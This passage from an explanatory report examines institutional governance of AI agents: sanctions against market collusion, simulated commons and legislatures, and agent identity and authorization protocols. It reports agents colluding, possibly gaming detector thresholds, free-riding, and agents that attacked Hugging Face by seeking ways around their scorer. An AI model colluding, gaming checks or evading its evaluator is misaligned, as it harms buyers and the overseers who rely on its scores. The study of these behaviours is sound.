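| Total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

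The written prohibition made little difference on average. With two GPT-5 Mini firms, collusion was worse under the prohibition (mean tier 3.60) than without governance (2.93). The governance graph lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. Treating each pairing as a single observation gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, the lowest possible with six pairings in a two-sided test of this kind.

The improvement was incomplete. No run under the governance graph reached tier 0, and about a quarter still showed strong or severe collusion. The detector triggered at least one enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs, and the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. If the threat of sanctions had fully deterred the firms, enforcement would have been rare. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round, so much of the improvement probably came from correcting firms that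 had already begun to divide the market.

### What the collusion tier measures

The experiment's main weakness is that the detector monitored concentration and specialization, which the collusion tier also measures. Firms received notices to diversify across goods and avoid specialization. A firm that followed this advice would improve its score even if buyers gained nothing.

Firms can also collude without dividing the market. If the two firms each made 30 units of each good, both goods would sell for $70, the same price as when the firms divide the market, and each firm would earn $1,500, slightly more than under competition. But the run would score tier 0 because neither firm specializes. The detector might flag their unusually similar quantities, but the collusion tier would not reflect the high prices.

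Firms may have adjusted to the thresholds. A firm could recover its standing only if concentration was no higher than 0.65. On the study's demand figures, average concentration was about 0.63 under the governance graph, compared with 0.54 under competition and about 0.80 without governance. This evidence is suggestive at most, because runs varied widely around the 0.63 average and the notices didn't give firms the exact threshold.

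Profits were about 16% lower than in the ungoverned runs, but fines and weaker collusion could both explain the drop, so it doesn't show whether buyers benefited. Prices and total output would be better measures because they show directly what buyers paid and received.

Agents can also specialize for innocent reasons. An agent that sees that one good costs $40 to make and the other $50 might put its capacity into the cheaper one without considering its rival. Two such agents would appear to have divided the market.

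Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, developed a test that can tell these cases apart. They define a cartel as a group whose members punish anyone who undercuts the others. They copy a simulated market where firms set prices partway through a run, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and keep the random draws the same. If both firms were charging 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next round of the copy and 1.81 in the original. The difference measures the rival's response.

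Tran and Yu prompted nine language models to set prices without further training, and only one punished cheating. The rest reached their prices in other ways, such as by anchoring on the size of the numbers in the prompt. Tran and Yu also trained small pricing agents, producing two types that earned the same cartel-level profits when paired with copies of themselves, so profits alone could not distinguish them. Only one type retaliated against price cuts, and it did so in four of nine training runs.

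*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that the mechanism matters less, since high prices harm consumers whether agents reach them through strategy or habit. This is a good reason to measure prices, but the right remedy still depends on the cause. A fine makes sense against a profitable conspiracy, but if an agent is merely misreading its market, better information might correct it at a lower cost. To help identify the cause in the Cournot experiment, a researcher could force one firm to start making its rival's main good and see whether the rival retaliates.

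### Separating penalties from warnings

The firms under the governance graph received notices and fines together, so the effect of each can't be determined from the results. Unlike the written prohibition, the notices changed each round, mentioned financial penalties, gave the firm's standing and explained how to improve it. In round 25, for example, one firm's notice listed a penalty rate of 100%, although the firm had last been fined in round 11.

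Prompt wording alone can greatly change how agents like these behave. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* describes agents that specialized by the second round under a neutral prompt about efficiency. Under a prompt that stressed competition, the agents took five rounds to specialize partially.

In the closest independent test, Garra tried a warning and a financial penalty separately. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds in a market based on earlier work by Fish and colleagues. Garra scored the final 50 rounds on an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The average was 0.569 with a prompt that discouraged actions that might undermine profitability. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered it to 0.242.

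The financial penalty lowered it further, to 0.080, without any warning. In each round, the program calculated a detection probability that rose with prices, multiplied it by the firm's accumulated overcharge, and subtracted the result from the firm's profit. The agents saw only the reduced profit. Garra searched their written plans and found no clear sign that they knew a regulator existed.

This supports the claim that penalties can change agents' behaviour without a notice. It also suggests that warnings alone can change behaviour considerably, unlike the written prohibition in the Cournot experiment. But Garra used one model and only seven runs for each combination of prompt and treatment, and calls the estimates exploratory. The penalty also required knowing the exact competitive price, which a regulator in a real market could only estimate.

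Garra's strongest treatment was to add a third seller that chose random prices around the old competitive level. This pushed the other two sellers' prices below the new competitive level in every run. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also found that collusion weakened as markets grew. The effect it measured fell from 36% with three patient language-model agents to 11% with four and 3% with five. A result from two firms may therefore exaggerate how much enforcement a larger market needs, although a detector in a larger market also has more possible combinations to watch.

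### Tuning and other AI models

Pierucci and colleagues chose the penalties by testing several versions in the same market. They discarded those that failed to reduce severe collusion, tried the best ones on a second family of models, and fixed the design before collecting the runs they report. This prevents them from reporting a lucky trial as their main result, but the design may still suit this market better than others.

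They also ran a few ablations, tests that change one part of a system at a time to measure its contribution. These varied how prominently notices mentioned fines, when firms earned credits, how many credits they could hold, and how long penalty levels lasted. The paper doesn't report the results, which might have shown whether the notices or the fines had more effect.

The experiment used small, inexpensive models from 2025. More capable models might understand the penalties better and comply sooner, or be better at finding conduct that the detector misses. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors. They propose testing larger markets and firms that can communicate. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment.

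Other work casts doubt on one of the framework's principles, that a governance graph operates identically for every kind of agent. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested a simulated regulator on three models that set prices. The regulator either logged their decisions, asked for one revision, or vetoed prices that were too high. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, while requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 beyond it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under every intervention and tended to set prices just under the regulator's cap. Designers therefore can't assume that identical rules will affect every agent in the same way.

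*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) found that rules and penalties agents wrote for themselves helped groups survive when resources were abundant, but not under fatal scarcity.

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) uses two kinds of control that would make a repeat of the Cournot experiment more informative. One compares the benefit of an institution with that of a more capable model. The other keeps the institution but breaks the mechanism meant to make it work. In the Cournot market, researchers could send the same notices without collecting any fines, or impose fines at random. If collusion still fell by as much as before, the link between misconduct and punishment could not explain the drop.

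### Training agents on sanctions

Pierucci and colleagues also want to use the institution to train models, which they call reinforcement learning through institutional feedback. Developers would collect records of agents behaving well under a governance graph and train new models to imitate that behavior, or they would reward the models for the profit left after penalties. This would build the outside control into the model itself and might reduce the need for constant fines.

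The pricing experiments by Tran and Yu suggest that such training may not carry over well to new situations. Their agents learned to take actions that their training rivals rewarded, but only actions they readily tried. None learned to start a costly price war against a cheating rival, even though doing so would have been profitable. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, agents learned to wage them, but in three of four training runs they did so mostly in situations like those where they had been forced to. Similarly, a model trained on one market's sanctions might comply in that market but collude in another with different goods or a different detector.

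## Simulated societies of AI agents under different institutions

The Cournot experiment is one of many simulations in which researchers give language-model agents roles, such as fisher or legislator, and something to share or decide. Each round, a program describes the situation to every agent in text, collects their choices, works out the consequences and reports them in the next round's text. The researchers then repeat the simulation under a different rule. Törnberg wants to build a research programme on this method, using matched populations of agents under different institutions. If the populations match, the rule explains any consistent difference between them.

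### Sharing a fishery

Several later experiments build on GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. Starting with a full lake, the agents can therefore take a total of 50 tons every month indefinitely. If they take 60, the lake starts the next month with 80. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A group survives if the fish last for 12 months. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic, one with sheep on a shared pasture and one with factories polluting a river.

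Each model played each scenario five times. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most models did not survive any run. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four best models from talking, their overuse of the resource rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable catch.

Many of these failures seem to come from poor arithmetic or foresight. When asked individually how much to take, models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and their scores on that test closely tracked how long their groups survived. Groups lasted four months longer on average when each agent's memory included a sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which people ask what would happen if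 everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so it may have helped simply because they no longer had to calculate it.

The agents could only persuade one another, which gave them little protection from a selfish newcomer. When a selfish agent joined an established group of four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3%.

### Newer models and unequal power

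*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested more recent models on a related game in which four agents drew on a pool of $120. When the agents were equals, GPT-5, o3 and Llama-3.3-70B kept the pool going for 12 rounds in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in two.

GPT-4o also survived every time, so the game is probably easier than GovSim, which would partly explain the newer models' success. Agents give up less by taking less. An agent that takes $3 from the pool earns $1 but loses 75 cents, because it also receives a quarter of whatever remains, so its net gain is only 25 cents. In GovSim, a fisher's reward is its whole catch.

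Borah then made one agent a king, who chose after the others and could take everything left. GPT-5 went from surviving in every run to surviving in none, and its pools lasted fewer than four rounds on average. GPT-4o still survived all five times. The king's subjects had no way to restrain it, so the group's survival depended on how much the king took. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that outcomes also depended on leaders' dispositions. In one comparison, groups with only competitive leaders collapsed after a single cycle, while groups with only prosocial leaders always survived.

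### Agents that write their own laws

The agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* had more power over their institutions. They shared a fishery like GovSim's and could propose laws as short computer programs. A checker ran each proposal on a copy of the game and described its effects, and then the agents voted. Laws that passed ran automatically every round and could cap catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents or expel a member.

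Eight models played each version five times. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that finished without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% with lawmaking, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (*p* = 0.21). In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28 units a round, while five agents needed 35. One of 40 groups avoided starvation in that version with lawmaking, and none did without it.

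The agents often drafted laws that would have reduced demand, then voted them down. Laws whose preview named a member to expel made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of these passed. The ballot's wording had a large effect. In a controlled replay, agents approved an expulsion law 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Giving the group a treasury of 100 units raised its success rate in the harshest version to 27.5%, mostly because agents redistributed the money and kept all five members.

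When agents design an institution, the result may depend heavily on who designs the ballot. A company that lets its agents approve changes to their own permissions would need to control how the software summarizes each change.

### Paying to punish free riders

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether agents would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to put into that group's pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. If all seven joined the same group, each token contributed produced 1.6 tokens for the group but returned only about 0.23 to the agent who contributed it. Each agent therefore earned more by contributing nothing, although all of them earned more if everyone contributed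 than if no one did.

One group had no sanctions. Members of the other received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend to punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave its target one. Enforcement created a second dilemma, because each agent was better off if another agent paid for it.

The table compares some of the models with people in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Free riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer.

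| | Mean contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

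The three o-series reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, generally contributed less than the others, and o1-mini's cooperation collapsed over time. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring better cooperation.

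However, the researchers deliberately gave the agents no goal. A model trained on problems with correct answers may have treated maximizing its own tokens as the task, so the experiment may partly measure how models interpret an ambiguous instruction. The pattern also has exceptions, since o3-mini on its medium setting never free-rode.

The models used rewards more than punishments, whereas people mostly punished. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, so the group loses nothing, while a punishment destroys four tokens. But a group that only rewards does little to deter free riders.

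Punishment can also backfire. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with smaller open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The option to punish raises contributions in human experiments, but here it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models where a comparison was possible, in one by about half of an agent's endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change. Heavy punishment may have discouraged contributors, or agents may have punished more because others were contributing less.

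### Rules for self-interested agents

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including both reasoning models and others, on single rounds of four games for two or three players, one of them the prisoner's dilemma. All six models defected throughout, so the earlier difference between reasoning models and others had disappeared, at least in these tests. The study then added four arrangements that can make it in a player's interest to cooperate: repeated play with the same partner, access to a new partner's record, a mediator that plays on behalf of those who delegate to it, and contracts.

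In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that makes any defector pay the other player 2. A lone defector now ends up with 1 and a lone cooperator with 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each still gets 1. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

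A mediator can achieve something similar by publishing its plan in advance. For example, it could cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Nobody can then exploit a player for delegating.

Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts and mediation worked best, while cooperation through repeated play weakened sharply when partners changed. Cooperation became more common under all these arrangements when the researchers simulated a society in which higher-earning models spread. The agents mostly justified their choices by self-interest, so the rules worked without relying on goodwill, which is good evidence for the institutional approach. But the program carried out every contract automatically, so the probability of a sanction in Ostrom's condition was 1. Outside the simulation, an agent trading with a stranger's agent would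 also need someone to verify what the stranger did and collect the payment.

### Democracy-in-Silico

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated ten legislative sessions in a political system of AI agents, with ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. DeepSeek-R1 played the politicians and citizens, and GPT-4o played the mediator. Each character had a detailed biography with traumas, fears and hidden agendas. One legislator, for example, was a former peace negotiator who feared becoming an authoritarian. The simulation introduced a 40% budget shortfall in the fourth session and a water shortage with rumours of corruption in the ninth.

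The design varied three institutions. Elections were either first-past-the-post or proportional. The constitution was either a minimal charter with weakly enforced rules or a fuller one with instructions for legislators and the executive to protect minority participation, explain trade-offs and put public welfare first. Debate was either free or led by the mediator, which drafted compromises.

The main measure was a Power-Preservation Index. A program searched the agents' speeches, bills and media reports for language about actions such as suppressing the opposition or bypassing the legislature. Each instance raised the score, with more severe language weighted more heavily.

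| | Minimal charter, free debate | Fuller charter, free debate | Fuller charter, mediated debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Polarization | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Srinivasan and Patapati conclude that institutional design is a powerful way to align agents, but their results support this much less strongly than the size of the differences suggests. All three columns of the table come from first-past-the-post elections, so they don't show whether proportional representation helps, and none covers mediation under the minimal charter. The number of runs is also unclear, because the table gives averages over several random seeds but the published settings specify one seed for each combination of institutions.

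The index also overlaps with the treatment. The fuller charter, which was included in the agents' prompts, told them not to manipulate procedure to favour those in power, and the index counted language about manipulating procedure. A drop in the index could mean that agents stopped seeking power or that they stopped talking about it. Some of the gridlock was also built in, because under the minimal charter the program could randomly block bills that had majority support. The experiment does show that prompts and a mediator can change how simulated politicians talk.

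### Testing a model within its institution

GPT-5 appears to manage a shared resource safely in a test with four equal agents, but dangerously in a test with a king. GPT-4o does equally well in both. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* proposes evaluating the "model-in-institution", which is useful in practice because a score for the model alone would not show this difference.

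The position paper argues that institutions must make their sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, rather than simply punish agents more. Suppose a coding agent uses too much of a shared computing budget and loses access to it. To change its behaviour, the agent needs to know which jobs caused the penalty. The penalty should come from someone with recognized authority over the budget, and should be smaller for one oversized job than for a week of hoarding. The agent should also have a way to regain access, because otherwise the group permanently loses a useful member.

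Most of the experiments above lack at least one of these features. In the public-goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, any member could punish any other, and agents' labels changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation as a fair enforcer. In the self-governing fishery, an agent could be expelled, a severe penalty, just because the group had one agent too many. Voters there became less willing to expel anyone when they were told in a note that expulsion required due process.

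A poster for the position paper acknowledges that the research agenda is unfinished and that testing large groups quickly becomes expensive. It also argues that people should have a say in the values built into agents' institutions for as long as people bear the consequences, even if AI systems can eventually run those institutions.

### From simulations to real deployments

Small changes in presentation can alter these results. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two actions listed in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. However, changes that only presented the same information differently had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to what agents were told or how the game was set up had a significant effect in 56 of 111. One such change, telling a model to reason step by step, lowered one model's cooperation rate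 by 99 percentage points.

Models may also be repeating what they have read. The prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons appear in many textbooks, and a model can reproduce a famous result without responding to the incentives. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally, rejection leaves both with nothing, but people still tend to reject offers below about a third. He changed the rules so that the responder got 40 points for rejecting, which made it better to refuse any lower offer. Only one of twelve models switched between rejecting and accepting at the right threshold. Another accepted every offer of 10 points, although rejecting would have given it 40.

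The model that got it right was the only one trained for reasoning, which complicates the finding that reasoning harms cooperation. A model that calculates its own advantage may be more likely to free-ride when nothing stops it, but it may also respond more reliably to a fine, and an institution based on penalties depends on agents taking the penalties into account.

Many of these studies ran each condition only about five times. Bin Tareaf's study is an exception, with 9,115 runs, but he still judged that none of his findings could be transferred to people. AI governance doesn't require that, because the agents themselves are the subject of study. The simulated agents do need to resemble the ones companies use, though, and his may not, because his models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

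The stakes are also artificial. A simulated fisher loses only points, and no owner's money or customers are at risk. It also can't break into the program that counts the fish, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways around their scorer. These simulations can therefore reveal bad incentives within a set of rules, but they give little evidence about agents that attack the rules themselves. Törnberg describes a setting closer to real work, MoltJournal, a journal for autonomous research agents that is meant to make its institutions programmable and observable.

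## Shared protocols for identity, permission and records

In the simulations, a program identified each agent, recorded every move and carried out every contract. Two companies trading with each other have no such program. Suppose a furniture importer's purchasing agent must get a safety manual translated into Portuguese for no more than $800, and the best offer comes from an agent at another firm. The importer's agent has to find the seller, and each side has to know whom the other represents and what the other is allowed to agree to. Afterwards, both firms need a record of the deal and some way to stop or reverse it.

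Two protocols cover parts of this. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed, connects an agent to tools and data. The importer's agent would place its order through A2A, and the translation firm's agent might use MCP to reach its dictionary and invoicing software.

### Finding the seller and checking its identity

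An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file that normally sits at a fixed address on its company's website. As Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), the card lists what the agent can do, where to send requests and how to log in. It doesn't disclose the agent's AI model, memory, tools or plans. Once the importer's agent places an order, it receives a task number, followed by updates on the task's state, such as working, completed or waiting for more information.

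Anyone can write a card that claims to belong to a well-known translation firm, so A2A lets the firm sign its own card. The firm signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and the importer's software checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the card. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, explains that the signature lets a buyer confirm the card came from the domain it names. AGNTCY adds a badge, a signed credential that contains the card and names its issuer. A company can tie its agents' identities to the login system its staff already use, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID.

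The badge shows where the agent's description came from. AGNTCY points out that deciding whether to trust the issuer is a separate step. A fraudster could register a plausible domain, issue a badge to their own agent and pass every check.

### Who authorized the purchase

The seller needs to know that the importer will honour what its agent agrees to. Websites often handle similar problems with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The person logs in to an authorization server and approves the program's request, and the server issues a token that the program presents each time it acts.

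MCP uses OAuth too. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in its July 2026 rules, requires a server to accept only tokens meant for it, so a dishonest dictionary service can't use the translation agent's token to open the firm's invoices. Each token also has scopes, such as permission to read files but not to change them. When an agent attempts something beyond its scopes, the server should refuse and list the missing scopes, and the agent can then ask the user for a token that includes them.

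However, authorization is optional in MCP. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), a software vendor's article, cites a study by Zhou and colleagues which found that 40.55% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers exposed tools without authentication. Some of these may be harmless public services, so the share that exposes anything sensitive could be much lower.

OAuth is also awkward between companies, because someone has to register the importer's agent with the translation firm's authorization server, then repeat the work for every other supplier. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, would remove this step by letting an agent identify itself with a web address where its company publishes its public keys.

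A2A lets an agent pause a task for approval. Suppose a rush fee brings the price of the translation to $900. The seller's agent can stop and ask for authorization. If the importer's agent is working for another agent, it can pause its own task too and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person.

A2A deliberately doesn't define what that person's "yes" covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. It does forbid agents to assume that one approval covers later messages about the same task, so a second fee needs its own approval unless the firms' software provides otherwise. A2A requests also have no field that names the operation. The receiving agent infers from ordinary text that the importer wants a translation, so a program that enforces permissions has no definite operation to check.

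AGNTCY proposes a signed authorization for each task, naming the person who approved it, the agents that passed on the request, the permitted action and an expiry time. AGNTCY has published an example but does not yet issue such authorizations. Today it can enforce only a standing list of tools an agent may use, with the option of sending a request to a person's registered device first. Even the proposed authorization could not enforce a task's purpose, because the manager describes it in prose and no server can reliably test a request against that description.

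### Attestation, records and reversals

Suppose the importer's manual is confidential and the seller has promised to process it with a particular program that keeps no copies. Cryptographic attestation can verify part of that promise. As the software loads, a chip calculates its hash, a short fingerprint, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The importer compares the hash with that of the program it approved. A match shows which software started on which kind of chip, but it doesn't show that the software is safe or that staff won't copy the translation once it leaves the machine. Neither A2A nor MCP provides attestation.

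An A2A task's number, history and list of output files are a good start for a record, but either firm could edit its own copy. To make edits detectable, the firms can include in each log entry a hash of the entry before it, and exchange signed copies of the latest hash. If the seller later changes the price in the third entry from $750 to $950, every hash after that entry changes too, and the last one no longer matches the importer's copy. This exposes later changes, but not entries that were false from the start.

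If the deal goes wrong, the importer may want to withdraw its agent's permission, stop the work or get its money back. AGNTCY checks its permission list each time an agent acts, so a manager's change can apply to the next action. A2A lets the buyer's agent ask to cancel a task, but the request returns an error if the task is already complete. Cancelling doesn't return the payment or delete the manual from the seller's computers. The firms need a contract, a payment provider or a market's transaction rules for that.

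### Who writes the standards

Companies wrote the first agent protocols and then handed them to industry foundations. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM merged its competing protocol into it that August. The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to host MCP and other projects, and A2A moved there in August 2026. By then the new foundation had 247 member organizations, including Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

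Governments work mainly through existing organizations. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched a group on trust and identity for AI agents in July with the backing of 54 governments. The group's specifications go to the ITU's security standards group, whose list of agent projects grew from eight to 25 in a year. In the United States, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has asked industry how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In September, Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards and suggested that the ITU supply the convention's technical standards.

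These efforts are at very different stages.

| Work | Stage | Use |
|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | Published, March 2026 | In production, with support from more than 150 organizations |
| MCP, July 2026 revision | Published | In use, with authorization optional |
| OAuth 2.1 | IETF draft | Basis of MCP's authorization rules |
| Identification by web address | IETF draft | MCP already recommends it |
| Authorization for a single task | AGNTCY proposal | None yet |
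| ITU group's work on agent identity | In preparation | None yet |
| UN convention on AI safeguards | Singapore's proposal | Supporters are asking for negotiations to start |

The figures for A2A come from *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), published by its new host, the Agentic AI Foundation. Formal status is a poor guide to adoption, since MCP's published rules already rely on two drafts. A standard also can't determine who must follow it, who inspects, or what happens after a breach. Biometric Update assigns those jobs to governments.

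Many companies have not yet examined the connections these protocols create. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) reviewed reports that 31 organizations submitted under a G7 code of conduct. Of the 26 that build or deploy agents, eight described assessing an agent together with its tools, data and connected systems. The organizations volunteered these accounts of their own practices, so practice among other companies may well be weaker.

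### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released an AI model called Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws.

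The order did not cover American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it shut down both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Checking passports at login would have covered only part of the traffic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's analysis, warns that such an order can also reach requests from companies' internal tools and autonomous agents. If the translation firm's agent calls Fable 5 through the firm's account, Anthropic can identify the firm but can't tell whether the request began with an American editor or a Canadian one. To exclude only the Canadian, Anthropic would need a trustworthy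 statement of nationality from the start of the chain that every agent passes on unaltered, and neither A2A nor MCP supplies one.

Anthropic had recently changed its privacy policy so that it could ask some users for a government ID. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* reports that the change caused an outcry and probably wouldn't help restore Fable 5. The accepted documents included a driver's licence, which doesn't establish citizenship in most US states.

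A targeted order stopped everyone because these checks were missing, but the lack of notice also mattered. With a few weeks' warning, Anthropic might have verified its largest customers one at a time. Access returned without a nationality check on each user, which would have been much harder than approving organizations. On June 26 the government let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 followed after Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

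### How browser makers enforced certificate logs

When a browser connects to a bank, it verifies the site's identity by checking a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to the bank's domain. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements, and browsers trust a built-in list of authorities. In 2011, almost any authority on the list could sign a certificate for any site, and the site's owner might never find out.

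That summer, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept connections to Google from Iran. Fox-IT, a security firm that investigated, counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered this certificate, nearly all of them Iranian. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found but did not tell the public. The attack came to light in late August, after an Iranian user reported a warning in Google's Chrome browser, which had its own list of the authorities that Google used. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

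Engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published in 2013. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs that anyone can read. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, and the browser checks for these promises before it accepts the site. A bank can then watch the logs for certificates it never requested.

Users also need to know that a log operator hasn't quietly removed an entry. The log hashes every certificate, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Any change to any certificate changes the root. The log can prove that one certificate is among about a million by supplying only 20 other hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A second kind of proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. An authority can still issue a false certificate,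 but these proofs make it hard to hide from the site's owner.

The IETF published the design as an experimental document, which obliged nobody to use it, but browser makers pressed certificate authorities to adopt it. Chrome required logging for one class of certificate in 2015 and for all new publicly trusted certificates from the end of April 2018. Apple followed that October. An authority that ignored the logs would have been selling certificates that triggered browser warnings.

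### When a protocol spreads

IPv6, the replacement for the internet's older address system, had no such enforcer. Every device needs an address to communicate on the internet, and the older system, IPv4, has room for only about 4.3 billion. The IETF published IPv6, which has vastly more addresses, in 1995. Thirty years later, only about half of Google's users connected to its services over IPv6.

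A simple condition helps explain the difference. Let *b* be what a company gains by adopting a protocol even if nobody else does, and *v* the further gain once everyone else has adopted it. If a share *s* of the others has adopted so far, the company gets *b* + *vs*. Let *g* be the loss that a gatekeeper imposes on companies that refuse, and *c* the cost of adopting. The company adopts when

*b* + *vs* + *g* > *c*, or equivalently *s* > (*c* − *b* − *g*)/*v*.

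Suppose *b* is 2, *v* is 16 and *c* is 10. Without a gatekeeper, nobody wants to move until half of the others have. If a gatekeeper can impose a loss of 9 on anyone who doesn't move, moving is worthwhile even if nobody else has, because 2 + 9 is more than 10.

Almost every term was unfavourable for IPv6. Companies could put many devices behind one IPv4 address, so *b* was small. The sites people wanted stayed reachable over IPv4, which kept *v* small. IPv4 and IPv6 can't communicate directly, so adopters had to run both, which made *c* high. Growth came largely from companies with a strong private reason to switch, such as mobile operators with more customers than IPv4 addresses.

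Certificate authorities had little to gain from public scrutiny, but for them *g* was close to the value of their whole business. *c* was also low because the logs worked with existing certificates and most website owners had to do nothing.

Agent protocols do well on compatibility. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, finds that the new MCP rules contain no fundamentally new ideas, only methods that many companies already use for their staff and software. An A2A card can offer the old and new versions of the protocol side by side. The private benefit of discovery and messaging is clear, because a seller whose agent is easy to find gets more orders. The private benefit of attestation and tamper-evident records is weaker, because the seller bears much of the cost while the buyer gets much of the protection. Those parts will probably need a gatekeeper, which could be a payment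 network that refuses payments from agents that can't prove who authorized them.

### Valid identity and bad conduct

OpenAI could have issued an accurate badge to every agent that attacked Hugging Face, and attestation would have correctly shown which AI model each one ran on, but no one could have predicted the attack from those credentials.

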